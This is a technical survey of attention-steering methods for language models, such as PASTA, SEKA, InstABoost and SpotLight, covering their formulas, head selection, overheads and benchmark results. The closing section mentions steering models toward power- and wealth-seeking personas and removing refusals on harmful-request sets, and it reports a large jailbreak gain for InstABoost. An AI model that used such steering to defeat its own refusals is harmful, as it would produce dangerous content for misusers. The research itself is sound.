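The standard attention function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is `torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention`. Its `attn_mask` argument can be a grid of numbers to add to the logits, where minus infinity knocks out attention at a position and a positive number boosts it. The function doesn't allow this argument together with `is_causal`, the setting that hides later tokens, so the user's mask has to hide them too.

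PyTorch chooses between several fast attention implementations, and not all of them accept a mask. According to a forum thread, *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?*, efficient attention and cuDNN accept one on Nvidia GPUs, but FlashAttention apparently does not. Support can change between versions, so users may need to check the version they have.

A mask is also an N × N grid, but if every head and layer uses the same bias, they can all share one mask. At 4,362 tokens the mask takes about 38 MB, and during generation each new token needs only a single row. This suits InstABoost well. SpotLight is harder to implement this way because it must compute the row sums to find a span's attention mass before it can set the bias. PASTA's multiplier is equivalent to a constant logit bias in the selected heads, so it could in principle run with one mask per head. The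 overheads measured for PASTA therefore come from its usual implementation, not from the rule itself.

### SEKA step by step

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, by Li, Niu and colleagues, introduced SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification). The first five steps happen once per model, before any steering.

1. Write contrasting prompts. One context reads "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." In one version a relevant question comes before it, in another an unrelated question about a climate model, and in a third no question at all.
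2. Record the key of the answer, "capital", in each version. Call these keys h⁺ (relevant), h⁻ (unrelated) and h (no question). The question can affect the key because it comes first.
3. Stack the keys from n answer tokens as rows and compute the cross-covariance Ω⁺ = hᵀh⁺/n. It measures which directions are strong in both sets of keys.
4. Split Ω⁺ by singular value decomposition, which gives a list of perpendicular directions and a strength for each. Keep the strongest ones until they make up a chosen share γ of the total strength.
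5. Put the kept directions into the columns of a matrix U and form the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along those directions and removes the rest.
6. When the model runs, replace the key k of every marked token with

k′ = k + gPk

The gain g sets the strength of the edit. Li and colleagues build a separate P for each set of keys in each layer (several heads share a set in these models). They edit only the sets where relevant and unrelated questions produce clearly different keys.

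The full method adds a second projection with its own gain, built from the weakest directions of the unrelated prompts. But in 12 of the 15 model-task combinations that Li and colleagues tested, the best value for this second gain was zero. In those cases the unrelated prompts only helped choose where to steer, and P may contain directions that are strong in all keys and have nothing to do with relevance.

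In *PRISM-Δ*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in the top directions of Ω⁺, which were often similar across heads in the same layer. They instead use the difference Ω⁺ − Ω⁻, which cancels anything common to both kinds of prompt. Together with a graded weight for each head, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at naming occupations from 90.9 to 92.4 per cent, so the shared directions did limited harm there.

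### The added logit can be negative

The edit changes the logit between position i and marked token j by

bᵢⱼ = g · qᵢᵀPkⱼ / √d = g · (Uᵀqᵢ) · (Uᵀkⱼ) / √d

The last expression is the dot product of the query and the key along the kept directions only. SEKA multiplies that part of the full dot product by 1 + g, so if it is negative, a positive gain makes it more negative.

For example, if keys have two coordinates, P keeps only the first and g is 1, the key (2, 1) becomes (4, 1). If we ignore √d, the logit for a position with query (1, 1) rises from 3 to 5. For a position with query (−1, 3), it falls from 1 to −1, so that position attends less to the token that the user wanted to emphasise.

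With S for the marked span and ψ for its old attention mass, the new mass in row i is

ψ′ = Σ_{j∈S} aᵢⱼ e^{bᵢⱼ} / (Σ_{j∈S} aᵢⱼ e^{bᵢⱼ} + 1 − ψ)

If every b equals the same constant B, this is the InstABoost formula. Otherwise the mass can rise or fall, and no setting of g guarantees that it rises in every row.

Li and colleagues got their best pronoun results from Gemma3-12B by setting the gain to −0.5, which shrinks the supposedly relevant part of the keys. They show attention moving to the marked text on one example prompt, which is weak evidence that the method amplifies attention, as its name implies. A user should measure the attention mass directly.

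Ge and colleagues point out that SEKA's boost varies with the content of each query, while a constant bias is the same for all queries. This may also be useful, because SEKA could in principle leave attention unchanged at query positions where the marked text is irrelevant.

### Mixing several projections

SEKA's best settings differ a lot between tasks. AdaSEKA, a variant in the same paper, prepares four projections, one from the synthetic prompts and one each from CounterFact, BiasBios and HotpotQA, then mixes them afresh for every prompt. In each steered head it takes the query q of the prompt's last token and scores how well q matches the top five directions of projection m:

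rₘ = Σₖ (qᵀuₘₖ) σₘₖ

Here uₘₖ is the k-th direction and σₘₖ is its strength. AdaSEKA divides the four scores by the largest absolute score to get the mixing coefficients αₘ, then uses P = Σₘ αₘUₘUₘᵀ in the same key edit. For example, scores of 6, 3, −1.5 and 0 become coefficients of 1, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.

The score has a flaw because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary: reversing both vectors in a pair leaves the decomposition unchanged. Reversing all five u vectors flips the sign of rₘ without changing the projection UₘUₘᵀ, so the software's arbitrary choice of signs can determine whether AdaSEKA amplifies or shrinks a component. Saving the vectors at least makes the result repeatable. The arbitrary signs may be one reason why AdaSEKA's tuned gain for Gemma3-12B was −5.0 on CounterFact and −0.4 on pronouns, while the gains for all the other models were positive.

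### PASTA retested on newer models

Li and colleagues compared these methods with PASTA on base versions of Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B) and Gemma3 (4B and 12B). They used three of PASTA's original tasks and dropped JSON formatting, because modern models do it almost perfectly without help. They marked the same kind of text as in 2023.

They also replaced the pronoun metric. The old one measured the share of pronouns that the model had changed, so an empty answer got full marks for leaving no "she" or "he" behind. The new score is

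P = w · |T_orig ∩ T_gen| / |T_orig|

where w is the share of pronouns converted and T_orig and T_gen are the sets of other words in the original and the generated text. An answer that converts every pronoun but keeps only half of the other words scores 0.5, and an empty answer scores 0. PASTA's high pronoun scores from 2023 come from the old metric, so they may be inflated.

The percentages in the table are averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's results. For PASTA, Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing heads and reported the best score for each task, which favours PASTA.

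| Method | New fact preferred (CounterFact) | Right occupation (BiasBios) | Pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Asterisks around the text | 53.1 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| AdaSEKA | 97.6 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| SEKA, random directions | 87.1 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| SEKA, random directions, all heads | 86.4 | 80.6 | 63.7 |

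PASTA still helps clearly on CounterFact. On the other two tasks its average is close to that of asterisks, and the pronoun average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Plain | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.14 | 95.76 | 95.82 | 95.18 | 94.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.00 | 98.10 | 98.86 | 98.56 | 99.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.42 | 98.86 | 90.98 | 98.66 | 99.88 |
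| Gemma3-4B | 41.34 | 38.86 | 67.39 | 81.53 | 93.76 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.92 | 95.78 | 68.47 | 97.70 | 96.88 |

On Gemma3-12B, PASTA lowered the score by 25 points, and the other two ways of choosing heads did worse. PASTA's original head search, which takes about two hours, also cut Gemma3-4B's score from 41 to 16. The 67 in the table came from a different choice of heads. PASTA is therefore unreliable on these models unless it is tested on each task separately.

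Asterisks are a much stronger baseline than they were in 2023, when they made LLaMA-7B's JSON formatting worse. On Qwen3-14B they slightly beat SEKA on BiasBios (90.94 against 90.28) and pronouns. They are easy to add and need no access to the model's internals, so it makes sense to try them first, particularly on Qwen3. They did little for CounterFact, where the model has to prefer a new fact over one it learned in training.

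The retest comes from SEKA's developers, who tuned up to four settings for each model and task on separate examples. *PRISM-Δ* isn't an independent check on PASTA, because its PASTA scores match those of Li and colleagues to two decimals and are probably copied. Ge and colleagues do report that SEKA reduced fluency, which accuracy doesn't measure. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, the fluency score fell from 4.64 to 3.68, about twice the drop under their own method.

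### What the learned directions contribute

SEKA did surprisingly well on CounterFact even with random directions. They raised Qwen3-4B's score from 45.0 to 95.0, which is over 90 per cent of the gain from learned directions, which reached 99.0. This is probably because a random projection onto r of d dimensions keeps, on average, a share r/d of any dot product. The edit then multiplies each marked token's logit by about 1 + gr/d, which raises any positive logit. Lengthening the keys might therefore be nearly enough for this task.

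The learned directions matter more for pronouns, where random ones did worse on average than no steering. Restricting the edit to selected heads matters too. On Qwen3-4B, random directions scored 90.4 in the selected heads but 42.0 in all heads, against 93.1 for the plain prompt. Li and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence that both parts of SEKA are essential. However, this comparison didn't include the learned directions in all heads. Their best setting for BiasBios on Gemma3-12B had a threshold of zero, which steers every head, and it scored 93.0, above the plain prompt's 91.3.

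### Thirty passages

Fast attention code matters most for long prompts. Li and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Unsteered models do best when that passage is near the start or the end and worst when it is in the middle. Steering roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage with SEKA raised accuracy for answers in the middle enough to reverse the pattern. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model, whether it emphasised the middle passages or all of them.

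Steering all 30 passages with SEKA helped mostly when the answer was near the start or the end. When the answer was in the middle, accuracy rose less and sometimes fell, which is unsurprising because steering every passage doesn't single out the one with the answer. Steering the middle passages helps only if the user has reason to expect the answer there. Ge and colleagues found that SEKA raised accuracy by 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points in each of the five models, averaged over seven answer positions.

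### Time and memory

Li and colleagues measured overheads on Qwen3-8B with 100 prompts from this test, averaging 4,362 tokens per prompt. They also included Selective Prompt Anchoring, which changes output logits.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory, 10 prompts at once | Peak memory, 1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.55 | 27.63 GB | 16.72 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.66 GB | 16.75 GB |
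| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.22 GB | 18.23 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.75 GB | not reported |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 5.87 | not supported | 17.71 GB |

SEKA adds 0.03 seconds, while PASTA adds 1.03 seconds, nearly tripling the time. PASTA's extra 23 GB is roughly the size of two copies of one layer's attention matrix at this length. AdaSEKA needs two-thirds as much extra memory as PASTA at this batch size, which is more than its description as a light method suggests.

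These differences shrink on short prompts because the attention matrix grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 100-token biography like Mary's, one layer's attention weights take less than a megabyte, so a user with a single prompt could ignore PASTA's memory use.

### Stored prefixes

Many services answer different questions about the same document. They process the document once, store its keys and values (the KV cache) and reuse them for each question, which is called prefix caching. In *LLMSTEER*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-8B took 2.04 seconds to process a 5,000-token context, but only 0.039 seconds to process a new question with the context already cached.

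Steering can eliminate this saving. If emphasis changes the output of one layer, it also changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it. AutoPASTA chooses which sentence to emphasize based on the question, so each question needs its own cache. AdaSEKA has the same problem because its projection depends on the last token of the prompt. But if every conversation starts with the same instruction, the user can steer it once and store the steered cache. When the marked span comes later, the cache for everything before it stays valid because earlier tokens can't attend to it.

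LLMSteer chooses which tokens to emphasise without using the question. It runs the model on the document twice, with two differently worded introductions, and adds up the attention each token receives. It then multiplies the weights of tokens that rank near the top both times. Gu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from each of three datasets. In one case the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from 72.9 to 82.0. Requests ran 1.4 to 4.8 times faster than with AutoPASTA.

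The selection rule is questionable, though. Tokens that always receive a lot of attention include the attention sink, and early tokens receive more attention because more positions can attend to them. Gu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of processing the document twice, so the improvement is weak evidence for their choice of tokens. The reported delays also assume that the steered cache already exists.

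Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the values in the cache after the model has read the prompt. The edit happens once, and the fast code then runs as usual. The service can keep an unedited copy of the cache for other requests.

### Edits that never reach the model

With fast code, an edit can also silently do nothing. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, by Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, has the clearest example. They studied Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that first writes a short explanation of the scene and then generates a path for the car. They added a bias to the image tokens that showed the vehicle ahead in 50 synthetic lane-change scenes.

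A bias of 4 in the last eight layers moved the planned path by 17 cm on average. The written explanation never changed, even when the text was generated with different amounts of randomness. A reader could easily have concluded from this that the model's reasoning was robust to the bias.

However, they had added the bias through the attention mask, and their code skipped any attention call that had no mask. A log of every call showed that the bias reached the path generator but none of the calls in the text part, which used fast code without a mask. The unchanged text therefore gave no information about robustness.

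Their other checks were careful. Runs with a bias of zero reproduced the original path exactly, and when they inspected the masks in five scenes, the values had changed by exactly 4.0 for the marked tokens and 0 for all others. They also used the same random seed for each steered run and its baseline. This was essential because changing the seed in three scenes moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, about 30 times as much as steering did.

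The study can't show that the path responded to the vehicle specifically, because Nagendra Prasad and colleagues didn't bias an equal number of unrelated image tokens for comparison. Increasing attention to an object also doesn't determine how the model will react to it. The path tended to shift towards the emphasised vehicle, which would be dangerous if the aim was to avoid it.

A similar failure can occur in text models. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Causal masking hint* describes a case where PyTorch ignores the user's mask and applies its own because the caller has not asked for attention weights. Any bias in the user's mask would be lost without an error message.

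A short check catches most of these failures:

1. Convert the marked token positions back into text, and make sure that they cover the intended words and not the first token.
2. Set the strength to zero and confirm that the output matches the unedited run, with the same seed and the same attention code.
3. Count the edited attention calls separately for reading the prompt and for generating the answer.
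4. In one layer, compare the logits just before and after the edit within the same call. A constant bias should change the marked ones by exactly B. For SEKA, compare the change with g · qᵀPk/√d.
5. Recompute the attention mass for a few rows with slower code, and record which tokens lost attention.

The last step can reveal an unwanted effect even when the output looks right. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, steered audio models towards one of six speakers by adding a bias to that speaker's tokens and subtracting it from the others'. Das had read the driving study, and confirmed that the edit had changed attention before using any run. In one model, 82 per cent of the attention that the chosen speaker gained at a bias of 2 came from the other speakers. At a bias of 5, steering worked on nearly 99 per cent of trials, but only 17 per cent of the gained attention came from the other speakers.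 The rest came from the prompt text and the attention sink in about equal parts.

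## Choosing which heads to steer and how strongly

After the user marks a span, the remaining settings are which heads to edit and how large the edit should be. Some methods search for a small set of heads, while others apply a weak edit to every head. The two settings depend on each other because an edit that works well in a hundred heads can ruin the output when applied to every head.

### PASTA's search for heads

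Zhang and colleagues find heads for PASTA by trying each one:

1. Take a small training set, normally 1,000 examples, from each of several tasks.
2. Steer one head, leave the others unedited, and measure the model's performance on each task.
3. Repeat this for every head, then rank the heads separately for each task.
4. Keep only the heads that rank among the top k on every task.

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each head separately on 1,000 examples takes 1,024,000 steered runs per task, or about 4.1 million for four tasks. At 50 runs per second, all four tasks would take about 23 hours. The user needs to do this only once per model, and fewer examples may be enough. When heads for JSON formatting were selected using 200 examples instead of 1,000, the rate of valid JSON fell from 95.6 to 95.0 per cent, and the rate of correct occupations fell from 86.8 to 84.2 per cent.

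The last step, which keeps only the heads that appear in all four tasks' top-k lists, is less selective than it seems. In LLaMA-7B, the top-300, top-400 and top-500 lists shared 25, 53 and 86 heads. Four unrelated rankings of the model's 1,024 heads would share about 1,024 × (k/1,024)⁴, which is 8, 24 and 58. GPT-J has 448 heads, and its top-350 lists shared 153, while unrelated rankings would share about 167. Lists that long mostly just exclude heads that do badly on at least one task. Zhang and colleagues steered those 153 heads when GPT-J's share of correct occupations fell to 18.63 per cent.

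LLaMA-7B's average was almost ten points lower when the search for heads left out the target task, and nearly all of the loss came from the two tasks where the marked text is an instruction. The score for changing pronouns fell from 96.4 to 83.7 per cent, and the score for giving the right occupation in JSON fell from 85.1 to 49.1 per cent. Scores on the two tasks with marked facts fell by less than two points each. The heads that help a model use a marked fact therefore seem to be a poor guide to the heads that help it follow an instruction.

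Reusing heads on a related model has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues took heads found in LLaMA-7B and steered them in Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Steering the heads common to all four tasks barely changed the share of outputs that were valid JSON (65.4 to 66.1 per cent) and lowered the share with the correct occupation from 61.8 to 56.0 per cent. Steering heads ranked on JSON alone raised these to 90.5 and 86.5 per cent. Their conclusion that fine-tuned models don't need a new search is therefore safe only for heads chosen on the task itself. A user with 200 labelled examples would do better to rank heads on those.

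Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Beyond some point, adding more heads still improved the format but worsened content and fluency. Testing heads one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, partly because of self-repair.

### The case for steering every head

Guardieiro and colleagues argue that a small constant bias makes this search unnecessary, because heads that hardly attend to the instruction will hardly change. The mass formula supports this argument as long as the bias is small. The table shows the span's new attention mass in two heads, with starting masses of 0.001 and 0.10.

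| Bias | Multiplier | New mass from 0.001 | New mass from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
| 4.6 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At a multiplier of 5, the first head's output moves only 0.4 per cent of the way towards the span's average value, compared with 29 per cent for the second. The bias therefore mainly affects heads that already attend to the span. At a bias of 10, this difference disappears and both heads attend almost entirely to the span.

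Steering all heads with PASTA harmed JSON formatting, which fits this pattern. An experiment with a much stronger edit fits it too. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, strips of six comic panels and tried to make it describe a panel they chose. They used a bias so large that the edited heads could attend to no other panel. The model described the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time when they edited 100 of the 1,152 heads, but only 0.9 per cent of the time when they edited all of them, because the text collapsed.

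SpotLight edits all heads, and its edit also has to be weak. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) re-implemented SpotLight with a target of 0.30, which the paper describes as the recommended value, and found that performance fell significantly. After a search on IFEval, it chose 0.10, the target Venkateswaran and Contractor used.

Guardieiro and colleagues also compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. InstABoost had a higher success rate than PASTA in all five groups of tasks, by 4 to 6.5 percentage points in four of them and by 59 points on jailbreaking. But this is a weak test of head selection, because they tuned InstABoost's multiplier between 1 and 20 and kept PASTA's at 100. Their version of PASTA also used a loose criterion for selecting heads, accepting any in the top 700 of 1,024 on each profiling task. The difference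 in success rates may therefore come mostly from steering strength. A fairer test would apply the same small bias to a well-chosen set of heads and to all heads.

For now, the evidence favours a small bias in every head when the user has no labelled examples. A large bias needs selected heads.

### Ranking heads by where they attend

Recording where heads attend is much cheaper than steering them one by one. Gandikota and Bau asked the model about each of the six panels in turn and recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to each panel. For 500 strips this takes 3,000 runs, and every run scores all the heads at once. Writing Aₖⱼ for a head's attention mass on panel j when the question is about panel k, they score the head by

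mass = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Das, whose audio experiments used the same kind of bias, compares this with a version that divides by the head's attention to all six segments:

selectivity = (1/6) Σₖ (Aₖₖ / Σⱼ Aₖⱼ)

Two invented heads show the difference, assuming that each behaves the same way whichever segment the question is about.

| Head | On the segment asked about | On the other five together | Mass | Selectivity |
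|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Ranking by mass puts A first, although A's attention hardly depends on the question. Its selectivity is close to 0.17, the value for a head that splits its attention evenly. Ranking by selectivity puts B first, although B gives the segments only a twentieth of its attention. Gandikota and Bau chose mass because a head that almost ignores the image can still appear perfectly selective after normalisation.

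Different rankings can find different heads that all work to some degree. Gandikota and Bau compared their own ranking with two earlier ones, which use a head's total attention to the image and how concentrated that attention is. Steering the top 100 heads from the earlier rankings directed the model to the right panel 69.0 and 60.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three rankings. Gandikota and Bau's ranking had a larger advantage when only ten heads were steered, succeeding 45.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 and 24.3 per cent for the earlier two.

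The number of heads matters as well. Accuracy rose from 36 per cent with five heads to 83.1 with 100, then fell to 73.0 with 200. The best number ranged from 10 in the model's 2-billion-parameter version to 500 in its 32-billion version, so 100 isn't a safe default. Gandikota and Bau tested these head counts on the same strips they used for their main result, so 83.1 per cent is probably slightly too high.

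Attention weights can also mislead when the aim is to find heads that do nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores in 14 models by zeroing the heads that each score marked as inactive. Using attention to the first token, they could zero 4.6 per cent of heads on average while keeping MMLU accuracy within one percentage point. Using the best of the other scores for each model, usually one based on the size of the head's output, they could zero 12.2 per cent. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct the figures were 1.5 and 19.5 per cent. A head that attends mostly to the first token may therefore still contribute to the answer. These results come from removing heads, so they don't show that heads with large outputs are good to steer.

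A ranking also finds only heads that match its criterion. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified several groups of heads that a vision-language model uses to describe items in order. Gandikota and Bau's top hundred included 23 of the 32 heads that read the current item, but none of the 16 heads in the "language" group.

### Six speakers in one recording

Das tested both rankings on three audio language models. In each recording, six people read aloud for five seconds each, and the prompt asked the model to describe what one of them talked about. Without steering, the models described the right speaker 6 to 16 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 16.7 per cent, but the automatic judge also marked an answer wrong if it matched none of the speakers, as 40 per cent of Ultravox's unsteered answers did.

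Das ranked the heads on 50 recordings and tested them on 50 others, biasing 100 heads towards each speaker in turn. With heads chosen by selectivity, the models described the target speaker 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of the time. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that matched no speaker.

| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Right speaker, selectivity | Right speaker, mass | No speaker, selectivity | No speaker, mass |
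|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 69.7% |

In Ultravox, the top hundred heads by selectivity and the top hundred by mass share only four heads, because the most selective heads have a median mass at about the 50th percentile. The heads with the most mass are also much earlier in the model, at layer 6 on average compared with layer 23 for the most selective heads. Das doesn't know why Ultravox differs so much from the other two models.

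The 1.7 per cent does not prove that mass is a bad criterion, because Das didn't test random heads in those early layers, and steering any heads there might have failed. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors, in line with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding, raised the figure to at most 20.3 per cent. Across six combinations of model and input layout, including three with images, selectivity was clearly better in four and about equal in two. Selectivity is the better default, though a user can compute both criteria from the same runs and test them.

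Each audio model was built from a text model, so Das ranked the text model's heads on transcripts and steered the heads at the same positions in the audio model. For Qwen2-Audio, Das used a related text model. The steering worked 80.8 to 95.0 per cent of the time, which suggests that users can sometimes reuse a text model's ranking in a multimodal model. Between 66 and 74 of the top 100 heads were the same in text and audio, compared with 20 to 25 expected by chance.

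A random two-thirds of the 100 audio heads worked about as well as the inherited heads among them, and better in SALMONN (86.4 against 77.5 per cent), so the inherited heads are not necessarily special. Steering still works well without a third of the heads, but not without half. In Ultravox, accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent with 100 heads to 69.2 with 50 and 28.3 with 25.

The work is a single-author preprint, and all three audio models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits. Compression could change which heads rank highest, and Das did not repeat the ranking at higher precision. Ranking Ultravox's heads again on different recordings gave 94 of the same 100 heads, so the ranking is repeatable, but this does not show that compression leaves it unchanged. The models also received only about the first third of the sixth speaker's speech, because their audio input stops at 30 seconds. The judge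 checked only which speaker an answer matched, so the 99.0 per cent figure gives little information about side effects.

Das also questions one of Gandikota and Bau's negative results. They steered Bunny-3B, another vision-language model, to the correct panel only 8.3 per cent of the time and concluded that it lacks comparable heads. Das reached 37 to 46 per cent on the same collection of comics. This fell to about 15 per cent when Das cropped the strip to its centre, which removes four of the six panels. Das can't show that the original experiment cropped its images, but anyone who finds no steerable heads should first check that the model's input includes the target.

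### Random heads as a control

Comparing the chosen heads with random ones shows how much of an effect comes from choosing the right heads. Das found that a single random set is often too unreliable a baseline. In one test on Ultravox, the 29 chosen heads steered correctly 38.3 per cent of the time. Five random sets, each with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set, scored 65.0, 0.8, 15.8, 32.5 and 38.3 per cent. With only one random set, the chosen heads could have looked much better or much worse than random, depending on which set was used.

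The five scores span 64.2 percentage points. In Qwen2-Audio, the scores for five random sets of 34 heads spanned only 2.5 points, from 13.3 to 15.8 per cent, so the spread in one model doesn't predict the spread in another. Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it comes from which heads are in the set.

If the chosen heads are no better than random ones, they will still beat all of n random sets with probability 1/(n + 1). That is one in six with five random sets and one in 20 with 19. Fewer sets are enough when the gap between the chosen heads and the random sets is much larger than the spread among the random sets. In Ultravox, ten random sets of 100 heads scored between 0.7 and 66.3 per cent, so the selective heads' score of 99.0 per cent is convincing.

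The success rate of a random baseline also depends on the pool from which the heads are drawn. Random heads from layers 20 to 35 steered Gandikota and Bau's model correctly 14.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.6 per cent for random heads from the lower-scoring half of the model. A claim that selected heads beat a random baseline should therefore state which pool the random heads came from, whether they were matched by layer, and how many random sets were tested.

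### Where the added attention comes from

Das traced where the chosen speaker's added attention came from in Ultravox. At a bias of 5, most of it came from the prompt's text and the attention sink, so "redirection" from the other speakers was no longer an accurate description.

Softmax attention weights sum to 1, so once the other speakers have no attention left to lose, any further increase for the chosen speaker must come from the prompt and the sink. For example, if a hypothetical head puts 0.03 of its attention on the chosen speaker, 0.15 on the other five and 0.82 on the prompt and the sink, raising the chosen speaker's share above 0.18 must reduce the 0.82.

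| Bias | Chosen speaker | Other five | Prompt and sink | Share of gain from the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.82 | |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 18% |

A bias of 2 already takes away most of the attention on the other speakers. Any further gain for the chosen speaker has to come from attention on the prompt and the attention sink, which the user did not mean to change.

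Das also measured how much attention each head took away from the tokens it normally attends to, defined as the smallest group that holds 80 per cent of its attention. At a bias of 5, that group lost at least a tenth of its attention in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for random heads from the same layers. The steering could therefore work partly by reducing attention to the prompt or the sink. Das suggests that biasing only the sink, and not the speakers' tokens, would help to settle this, but did not run that test.

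### Setting the strength

In both studies, raising the bias from 5 or 10 to 10,000 improved results only slightly. Ultravox described the chosen speaker 98.7 per cent of the time at a bias of 5 and 99.0 per cent at 10,000. In Gandikota and Bau's sweep, accuracy was 33.2 per cent at a bias of 1, 79.8 at 10 and 83.1 at 10,000. A bias of 10 already multiplies the odds by 22,000. Most of the gain came between 1 and 10, where they tested no other values, so it makes sense to put most test values in that range.

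Tests of steering strength should also measure whether answers stay relevant. Guardieiro and colleagues picked the setting with the highest success among those with an average fluency of at least 1 out of 2. That rule guards against broken text but not against over-focus. SpotLight's sad answer that never mentioned art scored 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so a setting that always produced such answers would have met the fluency threshold.

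The following procedure avoids both problems:

1. Divide the labelled prompts into three sets, for choosing heads, choosing the strength and the final test. Include several wordings of the request, since accuracy in Gandikota and Bau's experiment ranged from 64.7 to 83.1 per cent across five wordings.
2. Decide in advance how large a fall in relevance is acceptable.
3. On the second set, try biases of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which correspond to multipliers from 1 to 20. With selected heads, also try 4 and 5. For SpotLight, try targets from 0.05 to 0.30.
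4. At each strength, score success, relevance and fluency separately, along with the correctness of the content where the task has a right answer. Record which tokens lost attention.
5. Find where the effect saturates, meaning the lowest strength whose success is within sampling error of the best. With 300 prompts and a success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.
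6. Use that strength if relevance is still acceptable. If relevance falls too far before the effect saturates, use the highest strength that stays within the limit and accept the lower success rate, or repeat the sweep with fewer heads.
7. Run the chosen setting once on the third set, alongside the unsteered model and, if only some heads are steered, several random sets of heads at the same strength.

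## Attention emphasis and residual-stream steering tested on the same tasks

To make a model sound sad, a user can write an instruction and boost attention to it, or leave the prompt unchanged and add a sadness vector to the residual stream. Guardieiro and colleagues tried both on the same 15 tasks, and their InstABoost paper is the most direct comparison. Attention emphasis did better overall, but the set-up favoured it in several ways, and the most demanding tests by other researchers cover only steering vectors.

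### The fifteen tasks

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers repeated the tests on Gemma-7B. The tasks fall into five types.

| Type | Tasks | An answer succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise | a classifier gives the wanted emotion a score above 0.5 |
| AI persona | seeking power and seeking wealth, each with multiple-choice and open questions | it picks the matching option, or a judge model finds the trait in it |
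| Question answering | TriviaQA and TruthfulQA | it is correct |
| Toxicity | completing sentences that had led to toxic text | its toxicity score falls from above 0.5 to below 0.5 |
| Loss of refusal | AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests | a safety classifier judges it harmful |

For prompting and for the three emphasis methods, PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost, each prompt began with a short instruction. The one for sadness told the model to respond as if it felt sad and to express the feeling clearly. The vectors came from labelled examples instead. For each emotion, Guardieiro and colleagues took 500 sentences that expressed it and 500 that expressed one of the other five. They built vectors in five ways and added a random vector as a control:

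- DiffMean is the average difference between positive and negative examples, the recipe that Panickssery and colleagues used.
- Linear uses the weights of a probe trained to separate the two sets.
- PCAct is the first principal component of the positive examples, meaning the direction along which they vary most.
- PCDiff is the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples.
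- Projection adds nothing. It removes whatever part of the residual stream lies along the DiffMean vector.

The researchers tuned each method on separate validation prompts. For steering vectors, they searched layers 13 to 18, the middle fifth of the model, and strengths from 0.1 to 1. They let InstABoost's multiplier range from 1 to 20 and kept PASTA at its standard strength. Every chosen setting had to reach an average fluency of at least 1.

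Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. A fluency score of 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing. A response gets a 2 for relevance if it provides an answer, even a wrong one; a 1 if it only acknowledges the topic; and a 0 if it ignores the request.

### Results by type of task

The paper's summary table contains an error. Its rows for DiffMean and PCDiff are identical, although the text describes the two methods as good at different things. The task-by-task results in the appendix show that the summary table lists DiffMean's figures twice, puts PCDiff's under PCAct, and omits PCAct's. The table below gives success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the PCDiff and PCAct rows recalculated from the appendix.

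| Method | Emotion | AI persona | Question answering | Toxicity | Loss of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.043 | 0.160 | 0.590 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| Instruction alone | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.000 |
| Random vector | 0.033 | 0.255 | 0.535 | 0.310 | 0.825 |
| DiffMean | 0.527 | 0.015 | 0.575 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
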